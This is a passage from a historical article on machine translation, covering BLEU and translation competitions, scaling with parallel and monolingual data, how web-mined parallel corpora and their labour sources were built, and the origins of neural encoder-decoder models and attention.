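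Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test collections, and added up the matches over all sentences before calculating the proportions. They tested it on about 500 sentences of Chinese news, translated by three commercial systems and two people. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. A high correlation was not hard to achieve with only five translators, two of them human and much better than the machines. But BLEU also ranked the two closest machines in the same order as the judges did.

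A BLEU score means little on its own, because it depends on how many reference translations are used. The better of the two human translators scored 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four, since more references offer more chances of a match. The score is useful for comparing systems on the same sentences with the same references, so a test collection of a few hundred translated sentences could be reused for any number of comparisons without further human work.

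In 2003 Och published minimum error rate training, a method for finding the weights λ that give the best score, usually BLEU, on a small set of sentence pairs kept apart from the main corpus. With this method, phrase-based systems used human translations to set the weights as well as to build the phrase table and measure the result.

### The NIST and WMT competitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began running a yearly translation competition in 2001, and BLEU became its official measure. For the 2005 round, NIST selected 100 Arabic and 100 Chinese news articles and obtained four independent English translations of each (NIST, 2005). Google entered for the first time that year and ranked first for both languages.

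| System (main data track) | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| University of Southern California | 46.6 | 30.7 |
| IBM | 46.5 | 25.7 |
| Systran | 10.8 | 14.7 |

Systran was the best-known maker of rule-based systems. Its scores made rule-based translation look very poor, but they probably overstate the difference between the two approaches, because a measure that counts matching word sequences may favour systems that copy word sequences from translations.

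*The machines do the translating* (Och, 2005) attributed Google's entry to statistical models learned from parallel text and to computers that could handle huge data sets. Och had joined Google the year before. Access to more text does not explain the result, because the main track allowed only data from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor open to all entrants. Google's scores were almost the same, at 51.4 and 35.2, in another track that allowed any public data. Google may have used more of the permitted text than its rivals, or used it better.

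NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) again described its evaluations as an important contribution to "the direction of research efforts". The choice of Arabic and Chinese focused work on those languages. The common score also made it easy to see which methods helped, and researchers discarded those that did not, as Koehn and colleagues did with grammatical phrases. A small number of human translations therefore influenced which designs researchers kept.

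The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), held annually since 2006 and concerned mostly with European languages, ran the other main competition. Philipp Koehn, one of its organisers, sent the 2009 participants their automatic scores but reminded them that the official measure was human ranking of sentences. But entrants could get BLEU scores at any time while developing their systems, and Moses used BLEU to set the systems' weights.

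### Objections to BLEU and its successors

BLEU measures whether two translations use the same words, not whether they have the same meaning. If the reference is again "there is fresh fish on the menu today", the output "there is no fresh fish on the menu today" means the opposite but scores 66.1, higher than the 61.3 for the version that only leaves out "fresh". "Today the menu includes fresh fish" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

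Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU scores for single sentences were unreliable, but expected the errors to average out over a large collection. The errors do not always average out, because some kinds of system depart from the references more often than others. In the 2005 NIST competition, Linear B entered a system in which people who knew no Arabic improved the English by choosing among phrases the machine had suggested. Its BLEU score of 43.0 would have placed it sixth, but human judges ranked it first. NIST left the entry out of the ranking because the human help made the contest unfair, but BLEU had still underrated the translations.

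By then the field was looking for alternatives to BLEU. NIST (2006) used BLEU as its official score but also tried other automatic measures and human assessment. Human judgement had problems too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the pairwise comparisons at WMT often failed to produce a consistent order, because judges could prefer system A to B, B to C and C to A. Some automatic measures agreed with experts better than untrained crowdworkers did.

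Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly replaced BLEU with neural measures such as COMET, from the translation company Unbabel. COMET is trained on human ratings of translations. It takes the source sentence, the output and usually a reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give, so a correct paraphrase can score well. Major evaluations also pay professional translators to mark individual errors. These methods depend less on a single reference translation, but they still need people who can judge translations.

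### What more data bought

Google opened its statistical system to the public in 2006, at first only between Arabic and English. In *Statistical machine translation live*, Och (2006) explained that the company fed its computers billions of words, both monolingual text in the target language and human translations. According to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), Och's team searched the web for translated texts and found many good ones among the millions of books Google was scanning.

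Turchi and colleagues measured the effect of adding training data by training systems on samples of different sizes. For French to English they had 18.3 million sentence pairs, taken from the websites of the Canadian government, the European Union, the United Nations and other international bodies. Doubling the parallel corpus, and with it the English text for the language model, raised the score by about 1.5 BLEU points on sentences from the same sources but only 0.6 on news. For Chinese to English, with up to 5 million sentence pairs from the United Nations, the gains were 2.1 and 0.6.

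The gain per doubling of the training data stayed roughly constant as far as the researchers could measure, but each doubling required as many new translations as had already been collected. Additional translations helped far more when they were of the same kind of text the system would be tested on. The system trained on United Nations text would have needed about 180 billion sentence pairs to translate the debates of Hong Kong's legislature as well as it translated United Nations text with 10,000.

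To separate the two kinds of data, Turchi and colleagues trained French to English systems with every combination of ten sizes of parallel corpus and ten sizes of language model text. They then fitted the formula

BLEU = a × log₂(language model text) + b × log₂(parallel text) + constant

In this formula, a is the gain from doubling the text for the language model, and b is the gain from doubling the text for the phrase table. They compared their results with the Arabic-to-English results in a tutorial Och gave in 2005.

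| Test | Doubling parallel text | Doubling language model text |
|---|---|---|
| French to English, same sources as training | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| French to English, medicines agency | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| French to English, news | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Arabic to English, Och's tutorial | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |

Doubling the parallel text helped more every time, by about a third in the French experiments and by a factor of five in Och's. The type of text probably explains part of the difference. In the French experiments, the language model was trained on the English half of the parallel corpus, which was closely related to the test sentences, at least in the first row. Turchi and colleagues also added 10 million monolingual sentences from elsewhere to about 5 million from the parallel corpus, and scores on two collections of news rose by 1.8 and 1.4 points without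 any new translations.

These numbers measure the value of adding data to a system that already has some. Without a parallel corpus, a phrase-based system has no phrase table and cannot translate. Without a language model, it can still produce English words, but it chooses and orders them less well. But a developer who already had millions of sentence pairs could find monolingual text much more easily than new translations.

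Google took this furthest. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained language models on up to two trillion tokens, about 4,000 times as many as in the French half of Turchi and colleagues' corpus. Most of the text came from the web. The models were direct successors of IBM's trigram model. They were based on n-grams, which are sequences of n words, and predicted each word from at most the four before it.

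At this size, the usual methods for estimating the probability of unseen sequences were too slow. The team used a cruder rule and called it Stupid Backoff:

S(word | previous words) = count(previous words + word) / count(previous words), if the sequence occurs in the text

S(word | previous words) = 0.4 × S(word | previous words without the first), if it does not

If "there is fresh fish" never occurs, for example, the program looks up how often "fish" follows "is fresh" and multiplies the result by 0.4. If "is fresh fish" does not occur either, it shortens the sequence again. In their patent application, Brants and colleagues note that the scores do not have to add up to 1 over all possible next words, as proper probabilities do. Dropping this requirement saved a great deal of calculation and let many machines share the work.

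The scores kept improving up to the largest model. Each doubling of news text added about 0.5 BLEU points, but each doubling of general web text added only about 0.15. At that rate, going from one billion tokens of web text to two trillion (eleven doublings) would add about 1.7 points. In the French experiments, one doubling of the parallel text added between 1.2 and 1.8 points. The languages and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why Google collected both English web pages, which were very easy to add, and translations, which improved the scores much more for the same amount of text.

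Academic groups could not train such models for several years. Saphra and colleagues report that large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English until 2013, when an academic group won convincingly at WMT with modest hardware. They credit KenLM, a program for building and using n-gram models efficiently. Its developers trained a model on 126 billion tokens in 2.8 days on one machine with 140 gigabytes of memory. The model improved their WMT translations by 0.8 BLEU points on average. Moses had already given academic groups the methods for using parallel text, but they had lacked a way to use enough monolingual text.

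### Two readings of the period

In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that translation and speech recognition had become the great successes of statistical language processing because large sets of examples already existed "in the wild". These tasks are harder than classifying documents or finding the grammatical structure of a sentence, but people translate and transcribe every day because others need the results. Nobody routinely draws grammatical diagrams of sentences, so researchers have to pay experts to draw them, and the experts work slowly and often disagree.

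The Hansard, which Canada translated for its own reasons, supports this argument about parallel text. But the supply of such text was very uneven across languages. Saphra and colleagues point out that a lack of data was an obstacle to statistical translation for most other language pairs, and that researchers had to build corpora for Haitian Creole, Inuktitut and many Arabic dialects. The amount of existing translated text explains both why machine translation between English and French succeeded better than parsing and why translation between most of the world's languages did not.

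The rest of the article depends much more on monolingual text. It opens with a collection of word sequences that Google released in 2006, taken from a trillion words of English web pages. Halevy and colleagues argue that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate ones with less, and they cite both phrase tables, which come from translations, and n-gram language models, which do not. They suggest that a billion or so examples may be enough for many tasks. Judging by Turchi and colleagues' estimate of 180 billion sentence pairs, this was too optimistic for translation. Although they credit translation's success to parallel text, Halevy and colleagues end by advising researchers to learn from unlabelled data, such as monolingual text, because there is so much more of it.

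Writing in the time of ChatGPT, Saphra and colleagues call the same period the first era of large language models. They date it from a 2005 talk at a workshop on parallel texts, where Och showed that Google's translations improved steadily as the language model's training text grew to more than a trillion words. One of the four authors was in the audience and remembers established researchers fearing for their grants and doctoral students for their dissertations. Saphra and colleagues use this history to reassure researchers who felt the same in 2023, since the gap between Google and the universities eventually closed.

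The n-gram models can be called large language models almost entirely because of the amount of monolingual text they used. Only the language model in a translation system could be trained on two trillion tokens, because it needed no translations. By that measure it belongs with current models, since Llama 3.1 405B learned from about seven or eight times as much. In other respects the name is an exaggeration. The n-gram models stored short sequences, could not connect words more than four places apart, and were rarely products in themselves. Google's model helped choose among English sentences generated from a phrase table, which was built from human translations.

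Translation nevertheless gave Google a reason to build a language model of that size. Users wanted translation, and each increase in monolingual text improved its quality, as measured against professional translations. Translation was not the only possible reason, since other applications, especially speech recognition, also used large language models. Google's translation system used parallel text for the phrase table and the test, but almost all of its data was monolingual.

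## Who produced the translations, and how they became training data

Moses was free, but a research group still needed sentence pairs in the languages it worked on to build a system with it. From 2001 on, researchers gathered these pairs from European institutions, the United Nations, religious texts and film subtitles, and later from the wider web. Few of the translators, who included civil servants and volunteers, had machine translation in mind. Nobody knows who translated most of the text collected from the web, or whether a person translated it at all.

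### The main collections

Europarl, first released in 2001, grew out of an attempt to translate between German and English. Koehn (2005) explains that his program downloaded about 80,000 files per language from the European Parliament's website, which took several days for each language but was easier than negotiating with the people who ran the site. A notice on the site allowed reproduction as long as the user named the source. The language versions of each debate already matched paragraph by paragraph, so Gale and Church's method only had to match the two to five sentences within each paragraph.

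The second release had up to 30 million words in each of 11 languages. Koehn used it to build 110 systems, one for each direction between two languages, and their BLEU scores ranged from 10.3 for Dutch to Finnish to 40.2 for Spanish to French. He trained them all on the same debates, so differences between the languages explain much of the gap. Finnish often uses one word where English uses several, and its vocabulary in the corpus is about five times as large as that of English.

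The European Union also has to translate its laws. According to the European Commission's *DGT-Translation Memory*, each new member country must accept all existing EU law, so these laws exist in nearly all the official languages. The Commission published a parallel corpus of them in 2006 and the first version of its translation memory in 2007. By 2019 the memory had grown to 131 million segments in 24 languages, as the European Commission (2019) announced on the mailing list for Moses users.

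The United Nations released its documents in six languages in 2016. The Bible exists in far more languages, and its verse numbers make alignment easy, but a complete Bible has only about 31,000 verses. OpenSubtitles comes from a website where users upload film and television subtitles, which are much closer to everyday speech than laws or scripture. Researchers can download most of these corpora in common formats from OPUS, a site run by Jörg Tiedemann, a linguist in Finland. ParaCrawl and CCMatrix consist of sentence pairs that programs found on the web.

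| Corpus | Origin | Languages | Size | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl, release 7 | European Parliament debates, 1996–2011 | 21 | 0.4 to 2 million pairs per language with English | No known copyright restrictions |
| Commission translation memory, 2019 | EU law | 24 | 131 million segments, counted per language | Free reuse under the Commission's conditions |
| UN Parallel Corpus | UN documents, 1990–2014 | 6 | About 11 million sentences in all six | Free, with acknowledgement |
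| Bible corpora | Church and missionary translations | 100 in a 2015 collection | Up to about 31,000 verses per language | Vary; many modern translations are under copyright |
| OpenSubtitles, 2018 | Subtitles uploaded by users | About 60 | A few thousand to over 50 million pairs per combination | Free download; rights in the dialogue unclear |
| OPUS | Collection of existing corpora | Hundreds | Billions of pairs | Those of each corpus |
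| ParaCrawl, release 5 | About 150,000 websites | 23 with English | 223 million pairs | Compilation free; websites keep their rights |
| CCMatrix, 2021 | Web pages from Common Crawl | 90 | 10.8 billion pairs | Websites keep their rights |

### Finding sentence pairs on the web

In *ParaCrawl*, Bañón, Chen and colleagues looked for websites with plenty of text in both English and another European language. Their software downloads a site, machine-translates the pages in one language, pairs pages with similar wording and then aligns the sentences. A filter discards most of the sentence pairs. For German and English, it kept 37 million of 5 billion, or less than 1 per cent.

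The pairs that remained were useful, especially for languages that had few before. Bañón and colleagues added them to the training data of the WMT competition and measured the effect on neural systems. The score rose from 30.2 to 35.7 BLEU for Romanian to English, which had only 600,000 pairs before the addition, and from 25.0 to 25.7 for Czech to English, which had 52 million.

*CCMatrix* (Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues, 2019) searched for translations among 32.7 billion different sentences in 38 languages, all taken from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The two versions of a sentence could come from different sites.

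Their method starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns each sentence into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers. Sentences with the same meaning should get similar vectors whatever their language. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) presented the encoder, LASER, in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*. They trained it as half of a translation system. The encoder turned a sentence into a vector, and a second network had to produce the English or Spanish translation from that vector without access to the original words, so the vector had to capture the sentence's meaning. After training, they discarded the second network and kept the encoder.

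A search program then finds the nearest neighbours of each sentence in the other language. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and lower the further apart they point. A fixed threshold on this number works badly, because some sentences have many close neighbours that are not translations. Schwenk and colleagues therefore divide the similarity of a pair by the similarity of its competitors:

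margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / ((a(x) + a(y)) / 2)

Here a(x) is the average similarity between x and its 16 nearest neighbours in the other language, and a(y) is the same average for y. The program accepts a pair if the margin is above 1.06.

Suppose an English sentence about a tax deadline and a German one have a similarity of 0.85, while their neighbours average 0.70 and 0.74. Dividing 0.85 by the mean of those two averages, 0.72, gives a margin of 1.18, and the program keeps the pair. Two short greetings might have a higher similarity of 0.88, but if both have neighbours averaging 0.86, the margin is only 1.02 and the program rejects them. The rule can also reject good pairs, because if all 16 neighbours of a sentence are correct translations, none has a similarity far above the average. Schwenk and colleagues had used four neighbours in earlier work on Wikipedia, and raised the number to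 16 because a sentence is more likely to have several perfect translations among billions of sentences.

Comparing Japanese with Russian alone took about 8.7 × 10¹⁸ distance calculations. To make the search practical, the team compressed the vectors from about 130 terabytes to about 2 and divided the work among many processors. They found 4.5 billion sentence pairs, and a later version with 90 languages found 10.8 billion. Their English–German system, trained only on mined pairs, scored almost 4 BLEU points higher than the best single system at WMT in 2019.

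Schwenk and colleagues write that they achieved this with "no human translated parallel data". This is true only in that they gave the translation systems no ready-made parallel corpus. Many of the mined sentences were presumably human translations, and the encoder that found them had been trained on 223 million sentence pairs, including Europarl, UN documents and subtitles. LaBSE, a similar encoder from Google, was trained on 6 billion sentence pairs and 17 billion items of monolingual text, according to *Multilingual Sentence Transformer as A Multilingual Word Aligner* (2023).

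Mining can therefore produce more translation pairs, but these encoders needed existing translations for their own training. It is less clear how many they needed. *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), which introduced LaBSE, reports that adding parallel data made less difference when training began with a pretrained language model, although the quality of the pairs still mattered. An encoder can also work on some languages it was not trained on. *WikiMatrix* (2019), the earlier work on Wikipedia, used LASER to find sentence pairs in Sicilian and Lombard, which were absent from LASER's training data but resemble Romance languages that were included.

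### Why some languages have far more translations

Artetxe and Schwenk trained LASER on 8.7 million sentences for German, 173,000 for Swahili, 732 for Irish and 625 for Khmer. They tested it by having it pick the translation of a sentence from a list of up to 1,000. It was wrong about 1 per cent of the time for German, over 40 per cent for Swahili, about 95 per cent for Irish and about 80 per cent for Khmer. Mining translation pairs with sentence vectors therefore tends to work worst for the languages that most need more pairs.

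Much of the difference comes from official multilingualism. The Commission's translation memory includes Maltese, an official EU language with about half a million speakers, but not Catalan, which has several million speakers but is not an official EU language. The amount of text also depends on how long a country has been a member. The *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011* (2012) has 2 million sentence pairs for French and English but 400,000 for Romanian and English, because the Romanian text begins in 2007. Irish is an official language, but the translation memory has little Irish text because the EU did not regularly translate its existing laws into Irish.

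Commerce also produces more translation in many of the same languages. Bañón and colleagues identified 19,616 websites with at least 100 kilobytes of text in both German and English. For Maltese, they lowered the minimum to 20 kilobytes and still found only 438. French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese account for 73 per cent of the pairs in ParaCrawl. Companies have good reason to translate for large and wealthy markets, and tourism and exports add more text in the same languages.

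Missionaries have often translated for communities with neither a market for translation nor a government translation service, so religious texts are among the few parallel texts in many smaller languages. But they are a poor sample of ordinary usage. Artetxe and Schwenk included translations of the Quran in 42 languages in their training data and noted that the style and vocabulary differed greatly from those of news. A system trained mainly on scripture learns the translations used there, as with "hear" and "bravo" in the Hansard.

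### Errors and machine translation in the mined text

A corpus may list a language without containing usable text in that language. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check samples of up to 100 lines from 205 single-language or language-pair collections in three parallel datasets and two monolingual ones.

| Dataset | Type | Correct, all languages weighted equally | Correct, weighted by amount of text |
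|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | Parallel | 24% | 51% |
| CCAligned | Parallel | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl 7.1 | Parallel | 76% | 83% |
| mC4 | Monolingual | 72% | 93% |
| OSCAR | Monolingual | 87% | 99% |

The first column of percentages is lower because the smaller languages had more errors. In 15 of the 205 samples, the volunteers found no correct sentences. In WikiMatrix, most of the faulty pairs were real sentences in the right languages but not translations of each other. Its developers chose the margin threshold by testing translation between English, German, French and Czech, which may explain why the threshold failed for other languages.

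Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately concentrated on the smallest languages, and some volunteers did not speak the language they were checking. The percentages therefore do not describe the datasets as a whole. But Kreutzer and colleagues told the volunteers to forgive minor mistakes, so the audit was not unduly strict. The audit did not cover CCMatrix, which uses the same mining method as WikiMatrix with a different threshold.

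A correct pair can also be machine-translated. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) regrouped the pairs in CCMatrix to put all versions of a sentence together. This produced 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, of which 57.1 per cent existed in three or more languages. That percentage covers only sentences for which the mining program had found a translation, though news reports and blog posts have often misquoted it as the share of the web that is machine-made. The program found translations for 9.4 per cent of all English sentences in the crawl and 17.5 per cent of French sentences.

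The evidence that machines translated the sentences found in many languages is their lower translation quality. The number of languages alone doesn't prove it, since EU law exists in 24. Thompson and colleagues scored a million sentence pairs for each of eight translation directions, using a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Pairs from sentences in only two languages averaged 74.5, while those from sentences in eight or more averaged 68.3. The widely translated sentences were also shorter and more predictable. Most of the 100 that the researchers looked up on the web came from shallow advice articles, apparently written in English to earn advertising revenue and then translated in bulk.

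The effect is greatest in smaller languages. In the ten languages with the most text in CCMatrix, a translated sentence existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translations in these smaller languages, and a large share of all web text in them. This also affects monolingual training data, because a machine-translated Swahili article looks like any other Swahili text once a crawler has separated it from its English source.

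The mining method may exaggerate the problem. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER scores machine translations as closer to the source than professional ones, by about 2.8 percentage points on average, so a margin threshold probably lets in too many machine translations. On the other hand, the crawls date from 2017 to 2020, and machine translation has spread since. The European Commission reports that its eTranslation system delivered 19 million pages in 2017 and 890 million in 2025. The Commission's translators and contractors produced about 2.5 million pages in 2025, according to its *Key figures for 2025*. Much of the machine output probably never appears on the public web, but there is now far more machine translation for a crawler to find.

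### Yamada's supply chain

Yamada describes four routes by which translators' work reaches AI developers. The first begins when a freelancer delivers a text to a translation agency, under a contract that usually gives the agency or its client the rights in the translation memory. The agency then pays the translator less for later text that resembles a stored segment. In the second, agencies use their memories to train their own translation systems or sell the memories to others. In the third, developers collect translations from the open web without a contract with the translators. The fourth is post-editing, in which translators correct machine output and so produce errors paired with corrections.

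Yamada calls this unrecognised and unpaid teaching of AI "invisible teacherisation". Ownership of translation memories is central to his complaint. Clients tend to assume that paying for a translation covers every later use of it. A translator who has signed away the rights usually has no standing to sue, even if she can prove that a developer used her work.

The public corpora fit parts of this account. Europarl identifies each speaker and sometimes the language of the speech, but not the translator. Under its conditions of use, the translation memory that Steinberger and colleagues describe is the exclusive property of the Commission.

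Few of the best-known corpora came from freelancers' translation memories. Of the six sources used to train LASER, Europarl and the UN corpus came from public institutions. Global Voices, a news site, and Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences, rely on volunteers. The other two are Quran translations and OpenSubtitles. Schwenk and colleagues describe the subtitles as volunteer work too, but users also upload subtitles copied from DVDs, and paid translators often wrote those.

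Salaried staff wrote only some of the institutional translations. In 2025 the Commission's translation department produced 64 per cent of its output in-house and outsourced the other 36 per cent to contractors, including companies that may in turn employ freelancers. If the in-house share was similar in earlier years, public employees wrote about two thirds of the Commission's translation memory, but a single year's figure is not enough to establish this.

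No such estimate is possible for ParaCrawl and CCMatrix, because neither records who translated a page. Yamada says that these corpora come from public documents, subtitles and volunteer translation. This list omits company websites, where freelancers' work is most likely to appear. When a hotel pays an agency for a German version of its site, the hotel publishes the translation itself, and a crawler can collect it without access to anyone's translation memory. Freelancers may therefore have contributed considerably to open data, but mostly by Yamada's third route rather than the first two.

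The Commission's own systems are the best-documented example of the fourth route. Its translators have used translation memories since 1997. When a new document arrives, a database called Euramis supplies earlier translations of similar passages, and the finished translation is automatically added to Euramis. The Commission trains eTranslation on this database. Translators can use eTranslation's output as a starting point, so their corrections can become training data for later versions. In July 2026 the translation department also released a large language model, made by further training a model from the French company Mistral on Euramis data (Slator, 2026). These translators teach machines in Yamada's sense, but his complaint about pay applies less well to those on salary, whose employer openly reuses their work for a public service.

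Volunteer translations can also lead to disputes over ownership. In 2019 Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić published JW300, a parallel corpus in more than 300 languages taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose members translate its magazines without pay. It became a major resource for African languages, and Masakhane, a network of African researchers, built many of its first translation systems on it. But the website's terms forbade data mining, and the organisation refused Masakhane's request for permission. OPUS withdrew the corpus. The objection came from the organisation that owned the texts, not from the translators, as Yamada's account of ownership would predict.

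DeepL built a commercial product from published translations. Its founders launched Linguee in 2009, a search engine that shows how people have translated a word or phrase on bilingual websites, in EU documents and elsewhere. Linguee gave the company a large stock of sentence pairs, which it used in 2017 to train the neural system it released as DeepL. The translators had no contract with the company, so this is another example of Yamada's third route.

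Private translation memories are harder to trace. Companies and agencies have pooled theirs since 2008 through TAUS, an industry organisation that was also a partner in ParaCrawl, so the second route certainly exists. Yamada gives no figures for how much data has taken this route, and commercial developers seldom publish what they train on. Freelancers have the strongest grounds to complain about pay when their work comes from private memories, but this is also the source with the least evidence of how much developers used.

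## 2013 to 2016: neural translation and the invention of attention

A phrase table stores each phrase as a separate item. If a parallel corpus contains "fresh fish" many times but never "fresh trout", the counts for the first phrase don't help a system translate the second. A neural network instead represents each word as a vector. Training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways, so sentences about fish can also improve how the network translates sentences about trout.

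Researchers first used neural networks to supply extra scores for phrase-based systems. Jacob Devlin and colleagues greatly improved an already very competitive system this way in 2014, according to Koehn's *Neural Machine Translation* (2017). Others wanted to replace the phrase table, the word alignments and the language model with a single network trained on sentence pairs.

### The encoder-decoder network

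In *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models*, Kalchbrenner and Blunsom (2013) described a network with two parts. An encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which is a neural language model, predicts each word of the translation from those vectors and the words already produced. They trained the network on only 144,953 English–French sentence pairs of news commentary. It predicted human translations much better than an improved version of IBM's Model 2 did, with a perplexity more than 43 per cent lower. They also used it to choose among candidate translations from a conventional system. With one simple correction for length, it chose as well as the conventional system did with twelve scores.

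Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used recurrent networks for both parts. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. After each word it computes a new state h, which is also a vector, from the previous state and the vector x of the new word:

hⱼ = f(hⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

The encoder's last state represents the whole sentence, and the decoder uses this single vector in place of the source sentence when it predicts each word of the translation. Training adjusts both networks together to make the human translation in each pair more probable.

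Cho and colleagues still used their network inside a phrase-based system, to score the entries in the phrase table. This raised the BLEU score for English to French from 33.30 to 33.87. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used a larger network, with 384 million parameters, to translate without a phrase-based system. It represented each sentence by 8,000 numbers.

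Both groups used data from the 2014 WMT competition, which supplied English–French parallel corpora with about 850 million French words. About half came from the United Nations, 61 million words came from Europarl, and most of the rest came from two web crawls. Cho and colleagues selected the 348 million words most relevant to the news articles in the test. Sutskever and colleagues trained on a selection of the same size, about 12 million sentence pairs.

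A single network scored 30.59, below the phrase-based baseline of 33.30. Combining the predictions of five networks raised the score to 34.81, but the best WMT system that year reached 37.0. The baseline was an ordinary Moses system, but its language model was also trained on French text outside the parallel corpus, while the networks were trained only on the sentence pairs.

Sutskever and colleagues presented their network as a general method for turning one sequence into another, and mentioned question answering as another use. They said they chose this translation task because the training text, the test sentences and the baseline's candidate translations were publicly available. Yamada's description of translation as a "central laboratory" fits at least this case, since existing parallel corpora and a competition determined where researchers tested a general method.

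### Why one vector was not enough

The encoder has to represent a sentence of 50 words with as many numbers as a sentence of five. Cho's group found in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) that their networks had trouble with long sentences, and suggested that a network may lose some of a sentence's topics to keep others. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports good results only up to roughly 20 words and proposes cutting longer sentences into clauses.

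*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives the example of an English sentence of more than 30 words about a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network translated the first half correctly, but its French ended with words meaning "based on his state of health".

Sutskever and colleagues did not have this problem with long sentences. They fed the source words to the encoder in reverse order, which raised the score of a single network from about 26 to 30.6 and helped most with long sentences. Reversal puts the first source words next to the first words of the translation, and they thought this made the connection easier to learn. Their result showed that a single vector could hold enough information to translate long sentences, at least with 8,000 numbers instead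 of the 1,000 in Cho's network. But reversal should help less when the two languages order their words very differently.

Kalchbrenner and Blunsom had already pointed out a more basic weakness in the simpler of their two models. The sentence vector influenced every word of the translation equally, even though each word depends more on some parts of the source than others.

### Attention step by step

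Bahdanau and colleagues' model keeps a separate vector for every source word. One recurrent network processes the sentence from left to right and another from right to left, and the model joins their states at each word into a vector of 2,000 numbers that represents the word and its surroundings. Before predicting each word of the translation, the decoder computes a new weighted average of these vectors in a three-step process called attention.

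The first is to compute a score for each source word. If sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's state before it produces word i, and hⱼ is the vector of source word j, the score is

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

where a is a small neural network. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / (exp(eᵢ₁) + exp(eᵢ₂) + … + exp(eᵢₙ))

Lastly, the decoder adds up the source vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

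cᵢ = αᵢ₁ × h₁ + αᵢ₂ × h₂ + … + αᵢₙ × hₙ

Suppose the source is "the white house", and the decoder has produced "la" and should produce "maison" next. Let the scores be 0 for "the", 1 for "white" and 3 for "house". Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. If the word vectors had only two numbers, say (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), the result would be

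0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 2) + 0.844 × (3, 1) = (2.57, 1.07)

This is close to the vector for "house". The decoder uses it, along with its own state and the previous word, to predict the next word. With similar invented scores for the other two words, the whole translation might look like this:

| Next French word | Scores | Weight of "the" | Weight of "white" | Weight of "house" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
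| "la" | 2, 0, 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| "maison" | 0, 1, 3 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 |
| "blanche" | 0, 3, 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.786 | 0.175 |

The weight of "house" in the first row is useful because the choice between "la" and "le" depends on the noun. The training data doesn't mark which words correspond. The training algorithm adjusts the scoring network together with the rest of the model, using only the human translation as a guide.

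Bahdanau and colleagues compared networks with and without attention on the same 348 million words of WMT text. Both had a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language and replaced all other words with a marker for "unknown".

| System | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per sentence | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, trained longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
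| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added almost 9 points, and quality no longer fell with length, even for sentences of 50 words or more. But the network with attention beat the phrase-based system only on sentences without unknown words. It also scored below the single network of Sutskever and colleagues, which had no attention but was much larger and had a bigger vocabulary. The case for attention therefore depended on comparing the first two systems in the table, which were trained on the same data in the same way.

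Attention also had a forerunner outside translation. In 2013 Alex Graves had built a network that produced handwriting from typed text and used similar weights to keep track of its place in the text. His weights could only move forward, as a pen does. Bahdanau and colleagues note that this would be a severe limitation in translation, where a system often has to reorder words. Translation thus gave them a reason to let the weights fall anywhere in the source, although the idea of learned weights did not originate there. Their method needs a score for every combination of source and target word, or 900 scores for two sentences of 30 words. They considered this acceptable for sentences but a possible obstacle for other tasks. (Self-attention, introduced in 2017, applies similar steps to the words of a single text.)

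### Attention and word alignment

Attention weights resemble the credit that IBM's Model 1 divides among the words of a sentence. But Model 1 uses one fixed probability for each pair of words, whatever the context, and can divide the credit only when it has both a sentence and its translation. The neural network computes its weights before choosing the next word of the translation, and they depend on the context in both languages.

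Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often attention agrees with word alignment. They aligned the output of neural systems with its source using fast-align, a program based on IBM's Model 2. In five of six translation directions, the source word with the most attention matched the word aligned by fast-align 72 to 78 per cent of the time. From German to English, the figure was only 15 per cent. In their example, the attention weights are consistently off by one word, and Koehn and Knowles could not explain why. The German–English system nevertheless translated well.

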